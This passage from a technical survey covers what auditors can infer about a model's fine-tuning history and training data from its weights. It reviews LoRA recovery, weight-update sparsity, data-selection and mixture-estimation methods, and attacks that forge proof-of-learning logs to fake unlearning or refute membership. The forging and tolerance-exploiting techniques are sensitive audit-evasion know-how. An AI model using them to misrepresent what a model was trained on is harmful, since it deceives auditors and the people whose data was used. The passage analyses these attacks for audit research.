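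Later work has used low rank to reconstruct family trees and has also tried to prevent recovery. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes a protection scheme for base models and adapters, and reports that Spectral DeTuning's error stays high even with many adapters. The scheme would hinder an auditor as much as an attacker. A more basic limitation is that the auditor needs several LoRA children of the same unreleased model. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen knew of no developer that had released several LoRA-aligned versions of its own foundation model, and they left recovery from fully fine-tuned children as an open problem.

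### Reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning?

Full fine-tuning covers both supervised training and reinforcement learning, and for a while the number of changed weights seemed to distinguish them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning, in which the paper includes preference methods such as DPO, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

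A difference with few non-zero entries is sparse, but it need not be low-rank. Adding 1 to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes only 0.02% of its entries, but the difference has full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues report the ranks of the differences for four reinforcement-learning models. The average rank was more than 99% of the maximum, although rounding alone could make it that high.

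The percentages depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001, a threshold that misses real changes in very small weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bfloat16 value was identical before and after training.

| Starting model | Result | Training | Weights unchanged |
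|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Supervised | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | ProRL v2 | Reinforcement | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | UniReason, supervised version | Supervised | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | UniReason, reinforcement version | Reinforcement | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | UloRL | Reinforcement | 91.7% |

Every reinforcement learning run left more weights unchanged than any supervised run, but only three of the fifteen comparisons involved supervised training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of its matrix's standard deviation. By that rule, reinforcement learning changed no weights in either a 14-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning or a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA. An auditor who reports a percentage of unchanged weights therefore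 needs to give the threshold too.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Rounding accounts for much of the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these runs. These small steps add up in a 32-bit copy of the weights that the training software keeps, but a bfloat16 weight near 0.02 changes only after the total passes 0.00006, which takes about twenty steps in the same direction.

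Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates, so more of its changes show up in the stored values. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared. Their paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's both cite experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which 32-bit precision removed most or all of the sparsity.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. They compared five models trained from the same base by reinforcement learning on different data, and found that the runs had changed many of the same weights. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in either. In one layer, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, while chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. They conclude that the base model directs reinforcement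 learning toward particular weights. But rounding could also produce some of this overlap, because the values that can be stored are farther apart for large weights, so small updates to those weights tend to be rounded away in every run.

A sparse weight difference is not a reliable sign of reinforcement learning, because several methods can produce one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while two DPO runs on unfamiliar text left only 6.8% and 7.7% unchanged. Sparsity suggests that training made small changes, perhaps because the model already assigned the text high probability or because the learning rate was low.

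Comparing a model with the wrong base can hide even a real difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, DeepScaleR was made from Qwen 1.5B by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. An auditor who subtracted the original Qwen's weights from DeepScaleR's would find that almost every weight had changed and could easily miss the second stage. *GRRR* (2026) found that the supervised change was larger in every such sequence it examined, and that the later reinforcement change was nearly at right angles to it. If the later change is at right angles and a tenth as large, it makes the total difference only 0.5% longer. To detect the last stage, the auditor needs the checkpoint from just before it.

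### Comparing the directions of updates

The direction of the weight difference might identify the training method when its sparsity can't. Nikolich and colleagues tested this by applying several methods to the same base model, using the same written solutions to maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning on all the solutions and on only the correct ones produced differences with a cosine similarity of 0.977, so an auditor could hardly tell those two histories apart. The supervised difference had a similarity of about 0.06 with DPO's and 0.025 with that of online GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question.

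The DPO update was also about 13 times smaller than the supervised one, and the GRPO update about 10 times smaller. These sizes are poor evidence about the methods, because DPO used a tenth of the learning rate and far fewer examples, and GRPO ran for fewer steps.

An auditor also can't identify the training method just by training a reference model with each method and comparing its update to the suspect's. Repeating the same method with a different random seed produced updates with a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Raising the learning rate tenfold produced an update with a similarity of about 0.55 to the original. The seed mostly affected which inputs the LoRA update responded to. The strongest output direction, which is the column in the largest rank-one piece, had a similarity of 0.99 across seeds, so comparing these columns would be more promising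 than comparing whole updates.

### Estimating the size of a LoRA dataset

If the last stage was LoRA, the size of the update can also roughly indicate how much data the developer used. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on image sets of known sizes and found that smaller sets left larger singular values. They attribute this to overfitting, which sets in sooner with fewer images. Their method matches each layer of a suspect adapter to the reference adapter whose corresponding layer has the most similar singular values, then estimates the dataset size by majority vote across layers.

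| Sizes to choose from | Correct size | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 images | 69.3% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 images | 86.1% | 1.48 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images | 91.9% | 41.8 images |

These results come from a multiple-choice test in which the true size was always one of the options. Accuracy is highest in the last row partly because the options are so far apart. The references also used a known training recipe, which an auditor would have to guess. When the developer added mirrored copies of the images, accuracy on the middle range fell from 86.1% to 59.7%.

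The method may detect repetition more than dataset size. With a fixed number of steps, training repeats a smaller dataset more often. Sheikh trained one language-model adapter on 579 solutions about eight times each and another on 4,480 solutions once each, with the same number of updates. The repeated solutions produced larger adapter matrices. A large update could therefore come from a small dataset or from many passes through a bigger one, and the auditor would need to know the number of steps to tell which.

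*Learning on LoRAs* (2024) replaced the nearest-match vote with neural networks that take adapters as input. Its datasets include 3,900 image adapters with varied training settings and 2,000 adapters for a small Qwen2 language model. Networks trained on the image adapters predicted settings such as the learning rate, as well as properties of the training images. These networks also need examples with known histories, so their predictions are most credible for adapters that resemble those examples.

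### From observations to histories

The table applies only if the auditor has the right base model. Only the first two rows firmly rule out any histories, and rounding can create exceptions even there. The other rows list histories that would be surprising but not impossible.

| Observation | Histories it excludes | Histories it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values fall to rounding level after the 16th in every matrix | Ordinary full fine-tuning; a single LoRA run below rank 16 | One rank-16 LoRA run; two rank-8 runs; one adapter trained in several stages; full fine-tuning followed by compression |
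| Full rank, with no visible fall | A single low-rank LoRA run saved at high precision with nothing after it | Full fine-tuning; high-rank LoRA; LoRA followed by rounding, merging or more training |
| About 80% of bfloat16 weights identical to the base | Unlikely: long supervised training on unfamiliar text at a high learning rate | Reinforcement learning; preference training; supervised training on the model's own answers; a weak LoRA update merged into the weights |
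| Nearly all bfloat16 weights changed | Unlikely: a short reinforcement run at a very low learning rate, straight from this base | Supervised training, with or without later reinforcement learning; reinforcement learning at a higher learning rate |
| Unusually large LoRA update | None without a known recipe | A small dataset; many passes through a larger one; a high learning rate |

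## Estimating what data was used

Training on one example moves a model's weights along that example's negative gradient, and fine-tuning adds up many such moves. Examples like those the developer used should therefore have negative gradients that point roughly from the base weights toward the fine-tuned weights, and an auditor who has the right base model can search for such texts. But very different texts can produce the same gradient.

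Suppose a model has two weights, and fine-tuning raised the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.3. The auditor has four candidate texts. The last column gives the dot product of each text's negative gradient with the weight difference, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

| Candidate | Negative gradient | Dot product with (0.4, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.40 |
| B, a text much like A | (0.9, 0) | 0.36 |
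| C | (0, 1) | 0.30 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.25 |

Training on D would have moved the model mostly the wrong way, so D is an unlikely training example. A and B have the highest scores, but training on both would leave the second weight unchanged. A and C together fit much better. Their total has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the weight difference, compared with 0.80 for A and B.

### Choosing texts from a pool

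Morris, Yin and colleagues turned this idea into a method called SELECT in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025). SELECT searches a large pool of public text for a small set that would train the base model into something like the fine-tuned one.

SELECT needs a label for each text to compute the loss and its gradient, but the texts in the pool are unlabeled. For a classification task, SELECT runs the fine-tuned model on every text and uses the model's answers as labels, so it relies on the model's outputs as well as the weights.

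Gradients also change during training, and the developer's intermediate checkpoints are missing. SELECT replaces them with points on the straight line between the base weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ(a) = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁

A weight that went from 0.500 to 0.540 is 0.510 at a = 0.25. The score of a set of texts is then

sum over texts x and points a of −∇ℓ(x; θ(a)) · (θ₁ − θ(a))

where ∇ℓ(x; θ) is the gradient of the loss on x at weights θ. (The paper omits the minus sign, but a step downhill needs it.) Trying every possible set would take far too long, so SELECT adds one text at a time, choosing whichever best improves the running total.

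The formula doesn't quite capture this last step. It adds up separate scores, so it ranks A and B (0.76) above A and C (0.70). Selecting texts that complement one another requires taking into account the direction of their total gradient, which is the aim Morris and colleagues describe in words.

To save computation, the method uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses each to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.

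They tested SELECT on GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of each task. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on 1,000 passages that SELECT chose from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
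| DBPedia (14 kinds of subject) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (good or bad film review) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The fine-tuned model also labeled the random passages, so the first column already includes whatever the new classifier learned from those labels. The gradients account only for the gain from the first column to the second. Choosing the 1,000 passages with the highest individual scores gave 48.0% on AG News, well below choosing passages at random. Morris and colleagues suspect that these passages were too similar to each other.

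SELECT also worked on models trained to continue text. These results are measured in perplexity, which is 2 when a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, fine-tuned on web documents, SELECT lowered perplexity from 3.31 with random passages to 2.30, compared with 2.01 for the real data. For the 1-billion-parameter version, SELECT reached 2.61. Choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity, without computing any gradients, reached 2.63, so the weight difference contributed almost nothing for this smaller model.

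### A working substitute

High accuracy doesn't mean SELECT recovered the original data. Morris and colleagues used optimal transport to measure how far the selected texts were from the real ones. This method finds the least total movement needed to turn one set of text embeddings (lists of numbers representing meaning) into the other. For AG News, the distance was 1.11 with random passages and 1.07 with SELECT. For the larger Llama model, it was 1.331 with random passages and 1.329 with SELECT.

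Replacing all 1,000 selected texts with real training examples reduced the distance to 0.685. If that figure applies to AG News, SELECT closed only about a tenth of the gap between random passages and real data. All the passages it chose came from Wikipedia, while the real training set consisted of news articles. An auditor could report that the selected passages teach much the same task, but not that the developer used them.

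Running SELECT on several rival pools and comparing the results gives some evidence about the source.

| Pool | Accuracy on AG News | Accuracy on DBPedia | Accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own dataset | 81.8% | 60.3% | 75.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79.2% | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| General web passages | 74.4% | 48.9% | 67.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 36.3% | 11.3% | 67.5% |

The correct pool ranked first every time, but on DBPedia it beat Wikipedia by less than a percentage point. The narrow margin is unsurprising because DBPedia's texts derive from Wikipedia. The comparison can rule out film reviews as a news classifier's training data, but it can't reliably separate two similar corpora.

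Morris and colleagues also mixed real training examples into the pool, and both accuracy and distance improved as the share of real examples grew. They suggest that the method might be able to locate leaked training data. The trend alone doesn't establish this, because random selection from the same pool would also pick more real examples as their share grew.

The method assumes that the auditor knows which optimiser the developer used and for how many steps. Knowing the optimiser seems to matter little. Morris and colleagues tried all nine combinations of Adam, AdamW and SGD for the original model and the retrained one. SELECT's perplexity ranged from 1.97 to 2.73, while random selection never did better than 3.39. Results were worst when the original model was trained with AdamW, probably because its weight decay changes the weights in a way that carries no information about the data.

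### Estimating proportions

An auditor may care less about individual texts than about the mixture of training data, such as how much was code and how much was medical text. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these proportions from a base model, its fine-tuned version and labelled examples from each domain.

WARP also places pseudo-checkpoints between the two models, 15 of them in the experiments. At each one, it scores every sample by

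−g · v / ‖v‖

where g is the sample's gradient and v is the remaining distance to the fine-tuned weights, θ₁ − θ(a). On a straight line, v always points the same way and only gets shorter. Dividing by its length, ‖v‖, removes that change, so the scores differ between checkpoints only because the gradients do. WARP rescales the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1 and averages them within each domain. The result is a table with one row per domain and one column per checkpoint.

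The score isn't divided by the length of g, so a sample can score high just because its gradient is large. A gradient of length 10 at 80 degrees to the weight difference scores 1.7, while a perfectly aligned gradient of length 1 scores 1. A domain that the base model performs poorly on could look more common in the training data than it was.

Huang and colleagues convert the table into proportions in two ways. The simpler one averages each row to get a score s for the domain, and then applies a softmax:

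share of domain k = exp(sₖ / τ) / sum over all domains of exp(sⱼ / τ)

Suppose three domains have average scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With the temperature τ at 0.1, the estimated shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. With τ at 1, they are 37%, 33% and 30%. The scores rank the domains, but how uneven the estimated mixture looks depends heavily on τ, which the auditor has to choose.

The other way is to train a small neural network to convert the table into proportions. This requires models fine-tuned on known mixtures. Huang and colleagues made 40 for each dataset and model type, and repeatedly trained the network on 32 and tested it on the other 8.

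Their base models were BERT and GPT-2 small, each with little more than 100 million parameters, and every fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples. They used four classification datasets and treated each class, such as sports news, as a domain. The table gives the error in the estimated shares, averaged across the four datasets. The membership-inference baseline classifies each sample as in or out of the training data based on how much its loss fell from the base model to the fine-tuned model, then counts the results by domain.

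| Method | Error on BERT | Error on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with softmax | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Trained network given real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

The softmax version did worse than membership inference on BERT, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that it beat every baseline. The trained network had the lowest average error on both models, but it beat membership inference in only four of the eight combinations of model and dataset and lost in the rest.

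An error of 0.1 is also large when there are only a few domains. For GPT-2 on AG News, the best version was off by 0.115 on average, so it might estimate the share of a topic that made up 25% of the data as about 14% or 36%. On Yahoo's ten topics, GPT-2's error of 0.063 was barely lower than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares.

The real intermediate checkpoints gave worse estimates than the artificial ones. Huang and colleagues think this is because actual training paths are noisy. When they interpolated the artificial checkpoints along an arc instead of a straight line, the trained network's error rose to 0.130 on BERT and 0.172 on GPT-2, which is worse than guessing equal shares.

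WARP needs a complete list of domains, because its estimated shares always add up to 100%. If a quarter of the data came from a domain that isn't on the list, WARP would divide that quarter among the others, and the output wouldn't show the error. Huang and colleagues never tested this, since their samples always came from the same dataset as the training data. They also leave open whether a straight line is a useful substitute for training in several stages, which most current language models go through.

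### Learning from labelled adapters

If the last stage used LoRA, the auditor can instead train a classifier on adapters whose training data is known, as *Learning on LoRAs* did. But a classifier that reads the thin matrices directly may treat two identical updates as different, because different pairs of matrices can produce the same update. In the earlier rank-one example, doubling the column and halving the row would give the same weight difference.

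*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity with the singular value decomposition, which depends only on the product of the two matrices. Each singular value and its two singular vectors are passed to a transformer that predicts properties of the training data. The method uses only the adapter's weights and doesn't require running the model the adapter belongs to.

Han and colleagues themselves trained the adapters. AUROC here compares adapters that have an attribute with those that lack it, and 50% is chance. Macro-F1 is stricter because false alarms and missed attributes both lower it, and rare attributes count as much as common ones.

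| Adapters | Data behind each one | Attributes | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,177 for faces | 21 images of one celebrity | 40 | 89.6% | 50.4% |
| 11,788 for birds | One photograph | 312 | 73.7% | 18.3% |
| 20,000 for emotions | One text | 28 | 61.3% | 5.7% |

Removing the ambiguity mattered more than the choice of network. On faces, networks that took the thin matrices directly as input had macro-F1 scores between 6% and 16%, while an earlier design that handles the ambiguity within its layers reached 48.6%. The face classifier kept most of its accuracy on adapters for a neighbouring version of the same image generator, scoring 48.1%.

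The emotion adapters are the only ones in the table for a language model, and their result is by far the weakest. This may be partly because a single text changes a model very little. An adapter trained on thousands of texts could carry a clearer pattern, but it would also mix many attributes. Han and colleagues did not test merged adapters. In principle, the auditor could subtract the base model's weights from the merged model's and decompose the difference, as long as rounding hasn't obscured it.

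*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tested adapters with more realistic training sets. It used 36 adapters for a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, two for each of 18 public datasets in medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Each adapter was trained on about 1.5 million tokens. Rane then tested whether a classifier could identify the subject of adapters from a dataset not represented in its training. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

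| What the classifier used | Correct subject |
|---|---|
| Statistics of the adapter's weights | 42% |
| The model's internal activations on neutral prompts | 61% |
| The text the model generated | 64% |

The weights-only result isn't distinguishable from chance. Rane gives a 95% interval of 19% to 64%, after accounting for the two adapters per dataset being related. The statistics covered the size of the weight changes, the layers they were in and their singular values, but not their directions, so better measurements might improve the result. The statistics also depended on the LoRA rank. When Rane tried five adapters of rank 64, the classifier labelled all five medical, though only one was.

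Recognising a dataset was much easier when the weight classifier had already been given an adapter trained on it. Given one adapter from each of the 18 datasets, the classifier matched every remaining adapter to its dataset. It still made no mistakes after Rane added a third adapter for each dataset, trained on a new sample that mostly didn't overlap with the first. An auditor who suspects a particular dataset could therefore train reference adapters on it and on several alternatives, then check which ones the suspect adapter resembles. As with the estimates of dataset size, though, the true answer was among the options, and all the adapters had the same training recipe.

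### Asking a language model to read the weights

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (November 2026) tested whether a general-purpose language model could identify a network's training text without reference adapters. Kundu trained three small networks to predict text one character at a time, one on Python code, one on English Wikipedia, and one on romaji (Japanese written in Latin letters). Kundu then removed the parts that connect each network to characters, leaving about 7 million weights from the middle layers.

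Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, could analyse these weights with code but couldn't run any part of the networks. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, five per network. Five of those answers were correct, but they are no evidence that it could tell the languages apart.

Claude did work out some of what the weights computed. In every attempt, it correctly identified the attention head most responsible for copying repeated sequences, which Kundu had located separately by running the full network. It also estimated that the Python network distinguished roughly 75 to 100 characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two. The higher count is a useful clue because code uses many symbols, but Claude argued that it didn't fit source code. Claude also never considered romaji. The weights apparently held more evidence about the training text than Claude's answers reflected.

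Kundu was repeating an earlier study in which GPT-6 Astra identified the right language in all six attempts. The replication used a different language model and newly trained networks, so it doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar reliance on familiar answers. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the printed weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, this time without code. Claude recognised CIFAR-10, but it also answered CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It mistook Japanese characters for the well-known MNIST digits, and a highly accurate satellite image classifier for an animal photograph classifier.

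One of Ahmed's controls shows how a correct answer can mislead. CIFAR-10 has ten classes in a standard order, with vehicles in positions 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing what the network computes. Claude correctly grouped those four outputs together, but it named them by the standard order and so called the vehicles animals. It still answered CIFAR-10, with 72% confidence. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer, CIFAR-10 remained its best guess, at 45%.

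Claude was more reliable on a question that needed only arithmetic, correctly inferring that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. These classifiers keep a running variance for each channel, which starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way toward the current batch's variance at each step. If a channel's real variance is close to zero, its running value after three steps is about 0.9³ = 0.729. Current language models generally have no such running statistics, so an auditor can't use this clue on them.

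### What the auditor must supply

Every estimate in this section, except a language model's guess, depends on material that the auditor has to collect or make. SELECT can only return texts that are in the pool, and a classifier can only output subjects that are among its labels.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT | Base model; pool of candidate texts; nominally the optimiser and number of steps | A substitute training set |
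| WARP with softmax | Base model; complete list of domains; samples from each; a temperature | Rough shares of each domain |
| WARP with trained network | Base model; complete list of domains; samples from each; dozens of models fine-tuned on known mixtures | Better estimates of the shares, for similar training runs |
| W2T | The LoRA adapter; thousands of labelled adapters for the same or a very similar base model | Attributes from a fixed list |
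| Matching against reference adapters | The LoRA adapter; adapters trained with the same recipe on each suspected dataset | The closest of the suspected datasets |
| Claude reading the weights | The weights and a description of the architecture | A guess to check by other means |

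## When different training data give the same weights

A linear model with two weights starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1.5, 0.5). An auditor suspects that the developer trained it on a single example, with input (3, 1) and target 5. Training on that example would give exactly these weights, because its solutions lie on the line 3w₁ + w₂ = 5, and the point on that line nearest to (0, 0) is (1.5, 0.5). But training on the earlier tasks A and then B gives the same weights, and neither task contains this input. The auditor can report that the example would explain the weights, but not that the developer used it.

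Even a record of the weights at every step may not identify the training data. An example with input (6, 2) and target 10 has the same solutions, and its gradient is always four times as large. Training on it with a quarter of the learning rate therefore takes the model through the same sequence of weights.

### Rewriting a training log

A developer can offer better evidence than the finished weights by keeping a proof-of-learning log, an idea that Jia and colleagues introduced in earlier work. The log records the weights before and after each training step, the batch of examples used, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier repeats each step and accepts the log if, every time,

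distance between recorded and recomputed weights ≤ ε

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. The tolerance ε usually can't be zero, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order on the second run, which changes the rounding slightly.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how a developer could exploit this tolerance. If someone asks a company to remove their data from a model, the company can comply honestly by retraining without the data, but this takes a lot of computation. It could instead keep the recorded weights and edit the training log, replacing each batch that contains the person's data with one that gives nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The log then describes a training run without the data, although the model hasn't changed.

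Forging is possible because a batch's gradient is an average over its examples. Let σ² be the total variance of the updates that single examples would produce. For a random batch of b examples,

chance that its update is at least ε away from the mean update ≤ σ² / (b × ε²)

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Two batches within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so almost any two large batches are interchangeable. This argument applies only when both batches come from the same source, so it supports replacing some news articles with others, but not replacing news with film reviews.

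Thudi and colleagues tested the idea by training LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on MNIST's handwritten digits. To remove one image, they drew random batches without it and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were off by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from a pool of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

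Forged logs could also help a developer deny that a particular example was in the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) produced logs that omitted the disputed example for at least 98.8% of MNIST images and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The method failed for outliers, probably because no combination of ordinary examples gives a similar enough update. An auditor may therefore find it easier to prove that a developer used an unusual document than a typical one.

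A forged log shows that other data could explain each training step separately, but not that training on those data would have produced the model. The verifier starts every check from the recorded weights, so errors can't build up. In an actual run on the forged batches, each step would start where the previous one ended, and the model could drift from the recorded path. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the drift stays smaller than the error of the first forged step if the loss is strongly convex, the learning rate is small enough and later replacements also match closely. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so this result doesn't cover them. Dixit and colleagues also built a one-weight model whose loss has two minima. Changing only the first of its 20 training examples, from −0.5 to 0.2, makes the model end near 2 instead of −2.

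### How close is close enough

Whether a verifier accepts a forged log depends on ε. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how large the errors are when an honest log is recomputed. They trained four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, including a transformer, and recomputed every step ten times. The table gives the approximate size of the largest errors for LeNet with batches of 100 images.

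| Settings | Same GPU | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed order of operations | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Forging errors were usually far larger than honest ones. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with 32-bit numbers and at least 100 times with bfloat16.

Replacing a single example sometimes worked much better. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the forging error could be as small as the honest error, but in other cases it was nearly 100,000 times as large. Suliman and colleagues found that forging works best when the model's loss on the example is already low, because the example then contributes little to the gradient. But the forger has to replace the example in every pass through the data, including early in training, when its loss is high.

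Baluta and colleagues, whose work Suliman and colleagues discuss, argue that a verifier should accept no error. The table supports this for a verifier with the original hardware and software. A verifier with a different GPU would reject genuine logs under that rule, and raising the tolerance to avoid this makes forging easier. The tolerance also has to be much smaller than a training step. Suliman and colleagues describe another attack in which the forger logs a learning rate so small that every step is shorter than the tolerance ε, so any data will pass.

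These experiments concern approximate matches. Exact matches are a separate question, and the answer depends on the batch size. Suliman and colleagues proved that in a fully connected classifier, two different examples with ordinary labels never have exactly the same gradient. Larger batches can match exactly. Let d be the number of values in each input, b the batch size and h the number of hidden units in the first layer. If

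d × b > h × (d + b)

then infinitely many altered versions of the batch have exactly the same gradient. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and 100 hidden units, a batch of 115 is large enough. If the first layer has at least as many hidden units as the input has values, the condition never holds.

The altered images may contain impossible pixel values, such as negative brightness, which a verifier would reject. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid images and suspect the problem is computationally infeasible. Text would probably be even harder to alter this way, because tokens can't change by tiny amounts.

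### How rare the substitutes are

Dixit and colleagues approached the problem from the other side by measuring how much of the space of possible examples has nearly the right gradient. For linear regression, with inputs no longer than R and targets between −R and R, they proved that

share of the space within ε of the right gradient ≤ d/(d − 1) × ε/R²

With d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 1.1%. When ε is small compared with the gradient itself, a sharper bound shrinks in proportion to ε^d. Another bound, for a broad class of smooth losses, shrinks as ε^((d − r)/2), where r is the number of directions in which changing the input hardly changes the gradient. If d − r is 20, halving ε reduces this bound by a factor of 1,024.

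This doesn't contradict the result of Thudi and colleagues, because they kept ε fixed and made the batches larger, while Dixit and colleagues made ε smaller. The general bound also contains a constant that grows quickly with d, so for a fixed ε it may not be useful for inputs with thousands of values. Dixit and colleagues assume a smooth distribution of data when they estimate how rarely a random draw would produce a substitute, but web text contains many duplicates, which are perfect substitutes for each other.

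A forger can also find a different example with the same gradient by solving an equation, without relying on luck. In the opening example, input (3, 1) with target 5 gives a gradient of (−15, −5) at weights (0, 0). Input (1.5, 0.5) with target 10 gives the same gradient there. Dixit and colleagues note that adding a bias to the model removes all such exact alternatives. The gradient for the bias is the model's error on the example, which is −5 for the first input and −10 for the second.

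An auditor without a log is in a weaker position than the verifiers in these papers. False data must imitate thousands of updates one by one to fool a verifier, but only need to produce the same total change in the weights to fool an auditor who has just the base model and the finished model. Training on A moves the two-weight model to (1, 0), and training on the single example (3, 1) never takes it there, so an auditor could quickly tell these two histories apart with a log, but not from the final weights. The difficulty of forging a log is therefore no reason to think that a finished model has only one possible training set.

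### Reconstructing examples from a finished network

Some researchers have nevertheless recovered training images from finished weights alone. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, studied classifiers with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. If training continues long after the classifier gets every example right, the weights keep growing but their direction settles. For networks whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights, earlier theory says that this direction satisfies the optimality conditions of another problem, which is to find the smallest weights θ for which

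y × output ≥ 1 for every training example

The examples for which the left side is exactly 1 are said to lie on the margin. These are the ones that the network only just classifies confidently enough. The optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, include

θ = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i. The coefficients λ can't be negative, and they are zero for examples off the margin. The finished weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients from the examples on the margin, and no others can be recovered this way.

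The starting weights don't appear in the equation, so the auditor doesn't need the base model. They are absent only because the weights have grown so much that their starting values no longer matter, and ordinary fine-tuning of a language model stops long before that point.

Haim and colleagues started with random candidate images and adjusted the images and their coefficients until the sum came close to θ. They trained one network on 500 CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, and another on 500 MNIST digits. They recovered dozens of recognisable but slightly noisy training images from each network.

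This might work because there are more equations than unknowns. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.07 million weights, and each one gives an equation. Haim and colleagues used 1,000 candidates, each with 3,072 values and a coefficient, for about 3.07 million unknowns. But nonlinear equations can have more than one solution even when they outnumber the unknowns, and Haim and colleagues said they had no proof that the solution was unique.

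The conditions also favoured reconstruction. The researchers trained each network for a million passes through its 500 images, starting from unusually small weights in the first layer. Reconstruction became harder as the training set grew. They knew the valid range of pixel values and penalised candidates outside it. They also ran the reconstruction 100 times, which gave 100,000 candidates for each network, and chose the best by comparing them with the real training images. An auditor without those images would need another way to separate good reconstructions from noise.

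### Splitting and merging examples

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equation for θ has infinitely many solutions if the auditor knows nothing about the data. The proof gives a simple way to turn one solution into another.

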